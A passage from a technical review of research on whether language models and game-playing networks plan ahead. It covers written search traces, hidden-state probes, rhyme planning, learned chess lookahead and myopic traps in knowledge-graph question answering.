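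| The same, with illegal moves blocked | not tested | not tested | 98.9% / 54.70 |
| Local heuristic, imitation only | 99.7% / 9.54 | 100.0% / 20.27 | 94.9% / 73.21 |
| Local heuristic, after reinforcement learning | 99.8% / 8.56 | 100.0% / 16.99 | 99.1% / 64.08 |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer problems than the local heuristic in all three puzzles, even though it had access to its whole search history. Kang and colleagues conclude that this access isn't enough by itself. With pointers and reinforcement learning, the model solved every problem in Blocks World and navigation, and needed fewer expansions than any other method.

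The comparison with the local heuristic is somewhat unfair to the model that writes its own search, because the program around the heuristic always carries out moves correctly and reads the plan directly off its tree. The effect is largest in Sokoban, where blocking illegal moves raised the pointer model from 89.6% to 98.9%, level with the heuristic. This was possible only in the format with pointers, because checking a move requires knowing which position it starts from. A fair comparison of the two formats in Sokoban is therefore 89.6% against 85.9%, a much smaller difference than 98.9% against 85.9%.

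Neither format worked on the grid until the traces also recorded attempts to walk into walls. Kang and colleagues suggest that without those attempts, the search seems to skip its best option for no reason, which makes the rule it follows harder to learn.

### Where the pointers help

Some failed runs had found the goal but then written down a wrong plan. In Sokoban after reinforcement learning, such misread plans made up 71% of failures without pointers and 45% with them. Multiplying by the failure rates splits the failures like this:

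| Sokoban, after reinforcement learning | Found the goal, wrote a wrong plan | Did not find the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No pointers | 10.1% of puzzles | 4.0% |
| Pointers | 4.7% | 5.7% |

With pointers, the model solved more puzzles only because it was better at reading the plan off the trace. The search itself failed slightly more often. The pattern was the same in navigation. Without pointers, the model failed on 5.1% of the grids, and in most of these failures (4.8% of all grids) it found the goal but then wrote the route incorrectly.

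These splits are approximate. For traces without pointers, Kang and colleagues counted the goal as found if they could reconstruct a path from the visited positions, which may be a more lenient test than following the pointers. The pointers also seem to reduce the number of expansions, though in Sokoban the reduction of about 11 is only around two standard errors.

The misread plans are the most interesting result about planning depth. The models had often written everything they needed but still failed to connect the end of a line to its beginning. A player needs that connection to choose a first move based on what happens four plies later.

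### Traces from the wrong maze

Picking a plan out of a trace requires using its content. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, questioned whether written search helps models for that reason. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes, using traces from A\*. The algorithm gives each cell n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

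where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it and opens its neighbours. The trace has one line for every cell that the algorithm opens or closes.

A checker replays the trace and rejects it at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was never open. It also rejects the trace if the replayed search leads to a different path from the model's final answer.

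The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each problem came with a search of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for its own maze. Each model trained on 500,000 problems, either from mazes without loops or from grids of scattered walls, and was tested on 1,000 new problems of each type. A model's final path counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

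| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, unfamiliar caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | no traces | 0.1% |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | shuffled | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | shuffled | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

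The models trained on shuffled traces wrote a search of some other maze and then a correct path through the given maze. They can't have found the path from their traces, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces, and far better on mazes with scattered walls. A second training run from a different random starting point gave a similar result.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because shuffling only some of the traces lowered accuracy and shuffling nearly all of them restored it. They also speculate that the trace works like an addition to the prompt, which helps the model answer but need not make sense to a reader.

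This is strong evidence that a written search can improve a model's answers even when it isn't a search of the problem at hand. The other main claim, that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected, is less well supported for the models trained on correct traces. Combining their accuracy figures with their error counts for all five types of test maze shows a fairly close connection. Nearly every response with a valid trace had a correct path. When the trace was invalid, the path was correct in only about 3% of responses from the model trained on mazes without loops, and about 10% from the one trained on mazes with scattered walls.

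Part of this connection is built in, because the checker rejects any trace that does not match the final path, and about a third of all responses contained malformed text. The connection weakens on harder problems. In a separate experiment with longer searches than those in training, the share of correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on A\* searches written in English sentences. Here the content of the traces did seem to matter:

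| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mazes without loops, as in training | Mazes with long corridors | Unfamiliar caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Shuffled traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Correct traces beat shuffled ones on every maze type, by 23 points on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, since shuffled traces still produced a large gain over the untrained model. But on most mazes, training on answers alone produced the same gain or a larger one, so the shuffled traces added nothing there. This is better evidence about models that already know a language than the small models provide, though it comes from a single preliminary experiment.

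LinTree also counts against the view that content is unimportant. Pointers prevent misread plans in particular, which would be hard to explain if they merely made the text more regular. Valmeekam and colleagues write only that intermediate text can have a meaning for readers but doesn't need one, which is compatible with both sets of results.

### A chess model trained to search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model to choose its move by writing out a search. They began with a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained only on text about board games. Given a position, it could list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each, and it played chess at a high level without searching.

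They then fine-tuned it on flattened minimax trees with values from the chess engine Stockfish, mixed with more of the original data. The prompt specifies how many moves to expand at each position and how deep to go. The model writes the tree, passes the values back to the root and names a move, all in one response.

In one example, the model at first rated a move to d6 highest. It then wrote out the replies to its three highest-rated moves and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Across 5,980 positions, 99.6% of its trees had the requested shape. The model played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree.

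A myopic player would not switch moves because of what it found in the replies. However, Schultz and colleagues did not edit the trees to check whether the values in them determine the move. A longer response might help for other reasons, as it did in the mazes. A simple test would be to change one value deep in the tree so that a different candidate becomes best, let the model continue from there, and see whether its move changes.

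### Explanations for myopic choice

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the myopia they found in four-in-a-row, and note that more than one could be true. They did not test these explanations, but the studies of trained searches provide some indirect evidence.

**Attention may not carry values up a tree laid out in text.** To use a deep line, a model has to connect its last position with the candidate move that began it, possibly thousands of tokens earlier. Schultz and colleagues' chess model suggests that transformers can do this, at least for small trees in a fixed format. But the misread plans in LinTree suggest that the connection is easily lost when the text leaves it implicit, as ordinary reasoning traces do. Minimax is also harder than following a single path back to the start, because it compares many branches at each level.

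The explanation is therefore plausible for loosely written trees, but untested for the models that played four-in-a-row. A direct test would be to rewrite their traces so that each line includes a label for its parent node, then ask the models for the move again. If they started choosing the minimax moves, the layout of the text would have been the obstacle.

**Models may learn rules of thumb instead of minimax.** For example, an entrant might respond to the most obvious threat instead of comparing the ends of its lines. Trained models do depart from the procedures in their training text. The search model that Gandhi and colleagues trained didn't closely follow any of the 12 programs it had learned from. The positions it visited overlapped most with those of one of the depth-first programs, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models with shuffled traces must also have found their paths by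 a method that the traces did not describe.

None of this shows which rule the four-in-a-row entrants use to choose a move, and only some of the possible rules would make them myopic. For example, a player could pick the move with the most promising position anywhere below it in the tree, regardless of how the opponent might reply. That player would use its deep lines but not minimax. Chen and colleagues did not fit a model with this kind of rule.

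A model may be right to ignore deep lines if the positions it imagines are unreliable, since errors accumulate with each move. If it updates the board correctly 95% of the time, it reaches the right position after four plies only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Such errors are common in trained searches. Gandhi and colleagues' model made about two arithmetic mistakes per search, and most of the LinTree model's failures in Sokoban disappeared once it could no longer make illegal moves.

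These results support the premise, but they don't show that models ignore deep lines because the lines are unreliable. That explanation also seems too weak to account for what Chen and colleagues found. A line that is right 81% of the time is still useful, so a sensible player would give it less weight but wouldn't ignore it. Yet when Chen and colleagues fitted a model of choice with an adjustable weight on deeper positions to each entrant's moves, the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every entrant. If unreliability were the main cause, one would expect the entrants that track the board best to put at least some weight on their deep lines.

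Chen and colleagues could check this with the traces they already have by counting how often each model describes an impossible position or move at each depth. They could also give a model the correct board after every move it considers. If it still ignored the deeper lines, mistakes about the position would not be the reason.

Thinking takes people time and effort, so they have a reason to stop when it doesn't help. Training doesn't penalise a language model for unhelpful reasoning unless its developers add a penalty. Where researchers have added one, searches have become shorter. In LinTree, the pointer model went from 73 to 53 expansions per Sokoban puzzle while solving more puzzles, and Searchformer's searches also shrank.

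Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO, rewarding only the answer, to the model trained on correct traces from mazes with scattered walls. The share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, about 98% of traces were still valid after GRPO.

The length of a trace can also be unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. For one model, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of the A\* search was 0.98 on the kind of maze it was trained on, but 0.02 on problems with scattered walls.

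These studies make it plausible that unused text survives training because nothing penalizes it. But the lack of a penalty only explains why a model would keep writing deep lines that don't affect its choice, and one of the other explanations is still needed for why they have no effect. None of the studies measured whether the text that remained after a penalty had more influence on the answer, as it should if this explanation is right.

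The chess model could also help test Chen and colleagues' methods, because its training text contains real minimax searches. If their deletion test and their fit to moves both classified it as myopic, the same result for the four-in-a-row models would be much weaker evidence that those models are myopic. The deletion test could easily classify the chess model this way if it left the backed-up values in the text. If both methods instead detected the chess model's search, there would be considerably stronger evidence that the four-in-a-row models don't use the searches they write.

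## Looking for plans in the model's hidden states

A chess model that writes out a minimax tree could also plan without writing the plan down. It might choose a move before writing the first word of its trace, or reject a candidate because of a reply it never mentions. It might also write a line four plies deep while its hidden states hold no information about where the line will end. Editing the text can't distinguish these cases, so some researchers use probes to examine the network's hidden states.

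To build a probe, researchers run the model on many problems, save its hidden state at a chosen token, and label each saved state with whatever they want to predict, such as the final answer. They fit a small predictor, the probe, to some of the problems and test it on the rest. If the probe does better than guessing, the hidden states contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. If the probe fails, a better one might succeed.

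### Tele-Lens

Xu and colleagues call their probe Tele-Lens. A language model normally picks its next token by multiplying its last hidden state by a large matrix, L, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tele-Lens reuses that matrix, but first passes the hidden state through a small trained network, or adapter, so that the scores describe something later in the text:

H′ = GeLU((H + E(δ)) × A) × B

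P = softmax(H′ × L)

H is the hidden state at one token in one layer. A compresses it to 256 numbers, GeLU is a fixed nonlinear function, and B expands the result to the original size. The offset δ is the number of tokens to look ahead, from 1 to 8, and E(δ) is a learned vector that sets which offset the adapter predicts. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only A, B and E, not the language model.

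Xu and colleagues trained adapters to predict upcoming tokens, the final answer, and the length of the trace, with a separate adapter for each combination of target and layer. They dropped the offset when predicting the final answer, and replaced L with a layer that outputs a single number when predicting the length.

They applied the method to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained with GRPO on the study's tasks. They treat the smaller model's results as an "upper bound" on internal planning because its traces are more direct and roughly a tenth as long. The term is loose, since a larger model might plan in ways that a small one can't.

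Three of the 12 tasks need an explicit procedure: Parity (does a digit occur an even or odd number of times?), Cycle (does a path connect two points in a graph?) and Subsum (what is the last digit of the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list?). Five are mathematics or logic problems, and four test knowledge or reading. Every task has a fixed set of possible answers, which the probe for final answers requires.

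### Exact answers appear late

On Parity, the model goes through the digits and keeps count. Xu and colleagues recorded the probability that Tele-Lens gave to the right answer just after the model had counted each of the last four digits, and the highest probability after the counting was over. For the task-trained model, the results were:

| After the fourth-last digit | After the third-last | After the second-last | After the last | Peak after counting |
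|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-32B shows the same jump at the last digit, from 0.51 to 0.94.

The most informative figure is the 0.51 after the second-last digit. Suppose the model must count the 2s in 27252. After four digits the count is two, and the last digit is already in the prompt, where the model can attend to it. Looking one digit ahead would be enough to show that the total is odd, but Tele-Lens detects no trace of the answer at that point. On Cycle, too, the probability of the right answer stays flat until the model has written out a complete path or cycle.

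Parity is an extreme case, because a half-finished count gives no information about the answer. In a board game, partial analysis usually favours some moves over others, so the eventual move might gradually become decodable.

Predictions of coming tokens also got worse with distance. For the task-trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined after that. The decline was slower on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, whose traces follow a regular pattern. Accuracy was much lower on every task with Qwen3-32B.

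### Early signals that are only coarse

On knowledge questions, by contrast, Tele-Lens predicted the final answer well above chance from the first few tokens of the trace. These questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

Xu and colleagues think this signal is a vague impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan. Their evidence is that the probe's early predictions were right less often than Qwen3-32B's answers when it had to reply without reasoning. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a model that answers directly can use all its layers, while the probe has only one hidden state from one layer. The probe could well do worse even if the model had already worked out the answer.

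The early signal is still useful. Xu and colleagues measured the probe's confidence over the first five tokens and switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning when that confidence passed a threshold. The model then skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, so most of the trace seems to have been unnecessary for the questions where it was skipped.

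The length predictions show how a probe's success can be mistaken for evidence of planning. On most tasks, the first hidden states predicted the length of the trace poorly. They did well on Parity and Subsum, but there the model works through the input item by item, so a longer input means a longer trace. A probe can therefore predict the trace's length from the input's length, without any plan. In Cycle, the length of the trace depends on the path between the two points, which the model has to work out step by step, and the predictions were again poor.

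The same problem affects the broadest claim that language models plan ahead. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict six attributes of a model's response from its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The attributes were the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly. Simple probes beat the baseline on all six, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another for the same task, but less accurately.

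Dong and colleagues count any such success as "response planning", a very generous definition. It includes predicting whether an answer will be correct, which a model doesn't plan. A person who reads a hard algebra problem can guess that the solution will take many steps without having planned any of them. A probe could likewise predict the number of steps from the hidden states, because these represent the problem as well as whatever the model plans to write. Success on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, because signs of difficulty carry over from one set of algebra problems to another.

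The story results are harder to explain this way, because the opening sentence usually doesn't determine which animal the story will be about. Predictions of the animal were fairly accurate at the start of the response, got worse in the middle and improved again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model starting with a global intention, then focusing on local writing, then forming a clearer plan. The drop in the middle might also come from the probes, which the researchers trained on hidden states from the end of the prompt and then applied to states in the middle of the text. The researchers leave open whether any of the information in the hidden states influences what the model writes.

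Dong et al. and Xu et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For multiple-choice answers, Dong et al. used CommonsenseQA and a similar dataset, and asked the chat models for a short, one-sentence explanation before the answer. Xu et al. also found early signals on CommonsenseQA. Their "myopic horizon" conclusion rests mostly on tasks where the answer depends on a calculation the model hasn't done yet, and Dong et al. did not probe for the result of such a calculation.

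The findings on length are harder to reconcile. Dong and colleagues report strong correlations, while Xu and colleagues report mostly weak ones. The difference could come from the responses they studied, since a numbered solution to a school problem is much more predictable than a trace of thousands of tokens with false starts. Nobody has run both probes on the same responses to check.

### Rhymes: a plan one line long

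The best evidence that a language model plans words in advance comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They approximated the network with a more readable one made of millions of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the likely last word of the line changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which suggests the model was writing toward its rhyme.

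In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This shows that information held at the line break can control a word written several tokens later, which a probe alone can't establish. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The study therefore shows that such planning occurs, but not how often.

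In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the next token, so the hidden state at the line break contained information about the rhyme.

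An *activation patching* experiment tested whether the models used the rhyme information in the hidden state at the line break. It ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the hidden state at the line break from one run into the other. A model that relies on that state should switch to the other rhyme. Gemma-3-27B did so in up to 63% of completions, depending on the layer. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, patching the line break had almost no effect. Their hidden states at the line break contained the rhyme, but the rest of the network hardly used it and kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

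Ma and Rui's work also shows how a model can plan rhymes even if it looks ahead only a short distance on average. On ordinary text, their probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than word frequencies did. The rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it much better. A model may therefore look ahead at a few positions where the task requires it, and an average over all positions would hide this.

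*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. A model counts as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" will follow. With rhymes, models often identify the rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom choose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* reports that, in many models, altering hidden states can change the rhyme or the answer to a question.

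Even when these plans are real, they are short. A line of verse contains perhaps ten tokens, and the rhyme leaves few choices for the last word. Choosing a move by lookahead, by contrast, requires comparing several futures that each depend on how an opponent plays.

### Models that settle on an answer early

Several studies from 2026 examine when a reasoning model settles on its answer during a trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which also played in the four-in-a-row tournament. Their probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most. They compared its predictions with the answers each model gave when interrupted, and with another language model's judgments of whether the trace had reached a conclusion.

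On MMLU questions, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the beginning, long before the trace stated one. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, its accuracy started near chance and rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe and the reader of the trace improved during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text and the hidden states progress together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its hidden states and text did not fully progress together.

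They call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

This fits Xu and colleagues' division between knowledge questions and problems that need calculation, but they report that even on simpler tasks, the probe's predictions become stable only near the end of the trace. Model size may explain this difference. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and in those with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late. The type of probe could also matter. Boppana and colleagues first tried linear probes on single tokens, which performed near chance where the combined probe succeeded. Tele-Lens is more flexible than a linear probe, but it also uses one token at a time,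 so some of the late answers it found may have been present earlier in a form it couldn't decode.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the model's preferred answer at the end of each reasoning step. In several model families, this answer often changed at first, then became stable and confident within a single step, well before the trace ended. Later steps left its probability unchanged. Ending the reasoning once the answer became stable shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

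They call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that the steps have no effect on the answer. That goes a little too far. A step that checks an answer and finds it correct leaves the answer's probability unchanged, just as an ignored step would. But if the check had found an error, the answer might have changed. Deep lines in a game could work the same way, confirming most moves and occasionally ruling one out.

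A stable answer can also be a bad one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether a model will be right from finding when its preference stops changing. For example, a player that picks the first square it notices commits very early, whether or not the move is good.

### The next word or the final choice?

In traces about games, the model names many candidates before it chooses one. Just before it writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. If that candidate is also the final answer, a probe can seem to detect a decision when it has only detected the next word.

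Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this with puzzles in which the model weighs several named candidates. They took hidden states from just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They trained one probe on these states to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

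To check that the probe could detect an answer, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right candidate to the hidden states. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised Qwen's figure from 22.1% to 31.7%. So the probe could detect information in that form, though a network might encode its choice differently.

The result was reversed in an experiment with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, which used a probe that combines all earlier tokens. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option letter, even before the trace had mentioned any letter. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the earlier experiment, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes didn't train properly, so it isn't known which difference caused the reversal.

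In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues also swapped the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer almost never changed. In these puzzles, the information that controls the next name seems to have little influence on the final answer. Anyone who probes a game trace for the chosen move would need a similar control.

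### What stronger evidence looks like

A chess network gives the clearest example of internal lookahead. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network receives a position and rates every legal move in a single pass. It isn't a language model and writes no text. It keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers had a good idea where to look for information about a future move.

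The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In their main example, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. They wanted to know whether the network finds the knight move because of the rook's later move to h4.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that it does:

- **Patching.** They replaced the hidden state of a single square with the state from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the third ply ends could lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%, going by the average effect. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, no other square mattered nearly as much.
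- **A pathway.** One attention head often carries information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero sharply reduced the network's preference for the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect.
- **A probe.** A simple probe predicted where the third ply would end with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, it reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

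The probe result alone could reflect the problem and not a plan, which was also the objection to Dong and colleagues' work. The patching results answer this objection because they show that information about the third ply affects the choice of the first. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in written traces and found little of it.

The evidence has limits even for chess. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Their puzzles are also unusually tactical, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the square the first move went to. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work, finding that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, depending on the position.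 *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the lookahead in such a network, so it may look ahead correctly and still play a different move.

Leela's training and design also favored lookahead, because it learned to imitate the results of a search and has to choose each move in a single pass. The language models in the four-in-a-row tournament probably had no comparable training in that game, and they can write their analysis down.

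### Probing the four-in-a-row players

None of these studies used four-in-a-row traces, so they can't show whether the entrants hold plans that they don't write, or write plans that they don't hold. The experiment is feasible, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public. A researcher could run it on positions from the published games and proceed as follows:

1. Save the hidden states at the start of the trace, after the first comment on each candidate, and after each deeper line.
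2. Train one probe to predict the final move and another to predict the next square that the trace names.
3. Train a separate predictor on the position alone, as a baseline.
4. Find a line in which the opponent's reply refutes a candidate, and alter the position so that the refutation fails. Copy the hidden states at the end of that line from the altered run into the original one, and see if the final move changes.

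If the probe predicts the final move at the start of the trace much better than is possible from the position alone, the model has probably settled on a move before writing its analysis. That would explain why deleting deep lines makes so little difference. If instead the move becomes predictable only after the first comment on each candidate, and the prediction stays the same after that, the hidden states would support the myopic account that best fits the moves.

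If the patching in step 4 changed the move, it would be strong evidence that the model uses its deep lines, and that deletion had missed this because the verdict stayed in the text. If the move stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could still take the refutation from the original line in the trace.

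## Testing for lookahead by behaviour alone

Outsiders can't probe the hidden states or edit the traces of most of the strongest models, but anyone who can query a model can see what it chooses. They can therefore test for lookahead without using the trace, by giving the model a choice in which the option that looks best now ends badly. The model will tend to take that option if it judges only the next position, and to avoid it if it looks far enough ahead.

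### How a myopic trap works

The corner move in the noughts-and-crosses position was a *myopic trap*. Counting lines favoured it, and it lost by force. A network of linked facts can contain traps too. Suppose the question is "What language do people speak in the country where the director of *Casablanca* was born?" The player starts at the film and follows one link at a time. A program that compares each link with the wording of the question might give these invented scores:

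```
Casablanca (film)
├─ language (0.9) ── English                     dead end
└─ directed by (0.6) ── Michael Curtiz
    └─ country of birth (0.8) ── Hungary
        └─ language (0.9) ── Hungarian           answer
```

A player that chooses the link with the highest score goes straight to English, the language of the film. A player that also adds the score of the best following link chooses the second option, because its total is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, while English leads nowhere else and stays at 0.9.

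Like a puzzle score, a single choice of this kind is weak evidence of whether a player looks ahead. A player may look ahead, misjudge what follows and fall into the trap. It may also avoid the trap without looking ahead, either from memory or because it never rated the tempting option highly.

Matched pairs of problems would be more informative. The two versions look alike at the first step but differ several steps later, so the tempting option succeeds in one and fails in the other. If the player's choice changes with the version, the later difference affected it, unless that difference was also visible near the start. This test would measure effective depth without a reasoning trace, but it couldn't show whether the player looked ahead in its text or in its hidden states.

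### Traps in graph questions

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for traps in questions about Freebase, a large database of linked facts. Their two main question sets were WebQSP, whose questions mostly need one or two links, and CWQ, whose questions typically need two to four. Each question came with a section of the database that always contained a path to the answer, so missing facts couldn't cause a failure.

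A first link counted as a trap if it had one of the highest scores but either made the answer unreachable or made the path to it much longer than another first link would. At least one other first link had to lead to the answer. The researchers identified the traps from the network before any model made a choice.

They then compared three ways of choosing a link, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the default language model:

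- **Single step** takes the link with the highest score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and extends each of them.
- **Lookahead** follows each candidate for two steps, choosing the second link by its score, and takes the candidate with the highest total.

The table also includes FLARE, a deeper search that they designed. The accuracy figures come from an agent program called Think-on-Graph.

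| Method | Accuracy: CWQ / WebQSP | Trap at first step: CWQ / WebQSP | Average step of first error: CWQ / WebQSP | Reached the answer after an error: CWQ / WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 46.9% / 73.8% | 56.3% / 51.8% | 1.6 / 1.8 | 5.2% / 6.1% |
| Beam search | 51.3% / 77.1% | 72.4% / 69.9% | 2.0 / 2.2 | 11.1% / 12.9% |
| Lookahead | 52.7% / 77.9% | 24.7% / 18.9% | 2.8 / 2.9 | 21.4% / 26.4% |
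| FLARE | 58.1% / 85.6% | 17.8% / 14.6% | 3.4 / 3.2 | 29.6% / 31.7% |

Lookahead avoided most of the traps that the single-step rule took, and it recovered from errors about four times as often. But part of this difference follows from the definition of a trap, because traps are top-scoring links and the single-step rule always takes the top-scoring link.

The trap rates also can't describe all the questions. On WebQSP, the single-step rule took a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its errors. Even if it never failed after avoiding a trap, its accuracy could be at most

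48.2% + 51.8% × 0.061 ≈ 51.4%,

but it was 73.8%. Presumably the rates cover only questions that contain a trap, or the language model knew some answers without finding a path to them.

This makes it harder to accept Wang and colleagues' claim that early commitment is the main cause of failure. In its favour, they report that the methods performed equally well when forced to start with a correct link, and that all of them failed when forced into a trap. But on CWQ, lookahead took fewer than half as many traps as the single-step rule and gained only 5.8 points of accuracy. Beam search took more traps than the single-step rule and still gained 4.4 points. Other errors must account for many of the failures.

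### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions about players that rely on a fixed score for each step. A player that always takes the highest-scoring step can do arbitrarily badly. Beam search can fail in the same way, however many paths it keeps. In some problems, every such player gets nothing, while a player that looks one step past each candidate gets the best possible result.

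To prove the first, take any position where one door scores higher than the other, say 0.9 for the left door and 0.4 for the right. Build a problem around these scores in which going through either door earns nothing, the left room's only exit also earns nothing, and the right room's only exit earns M points. The player goes left and ends with 0 instead of M. Since M can be any number, the loss can be as large as one likes.

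Small changes to this example prove the other two. For beam search, the change is to add more worthless doors than the search can keep, each with a higher score than the right-hand door. The search then discards the right-hand door before it reaches the exit. A player that checks the exits finds 0 behind the left-hand door and M behind the right-hand one, so it goes right.

These results concern the worst case, because the proof starts with a score and then constructs a problem on which that score fails. If the score already reflected what lay behind each door, it would be 0 for the left and M for the right, and the single-step rule would choose perfectly, like the noughts-and-crosses player with a table of true outcomes. Training can bring a model's scores closer to such true values. The propositions rule out a guarantee for players with a fixed, possibly misleading score, but they don't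 establish how often a good one-step player fails on ordinary problems.

A similar construction also defeats deeper search. If a player looks k steps ahead, the designer can put every reward one step beyond that. Over H steps, the player then loses at least

⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

times the largest single reward, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 steps and a lookahead of two, it misses four such rewards. Any fixed depth of lookahead has its own traps.

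### FLARE

FLARE stands for "Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation". Before each step, it simulates 16 walks of up to three links. A language model proposes up to eight links at each point, then scores whole walks by comparing them with one another. The program credits each walk's score to every link along it. FLARE then takes whichever opening link has the best average score and searches again from the new position.

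To decide where the next simulated walk should go, it picks the link with the highest value of

Q(a) + 1.4 × √(ln N / (n(a) + 1)).

Q(a) is the average result of the walks through link a, n(a) is the number of those walks, and N is the number of visits to the current point. Suppose after eight visits, one link has an average of 0.6 from five walks and another has 0.4 from one walk. The formula gives 1.42 for the first and 1.83 for the second, so the program tries the second link again, because a single walk is weak evidence against it.

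Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with four language models, each in two agent programs, and added a third set of questions, GrailQA. These are the averages over all eight combinations:

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
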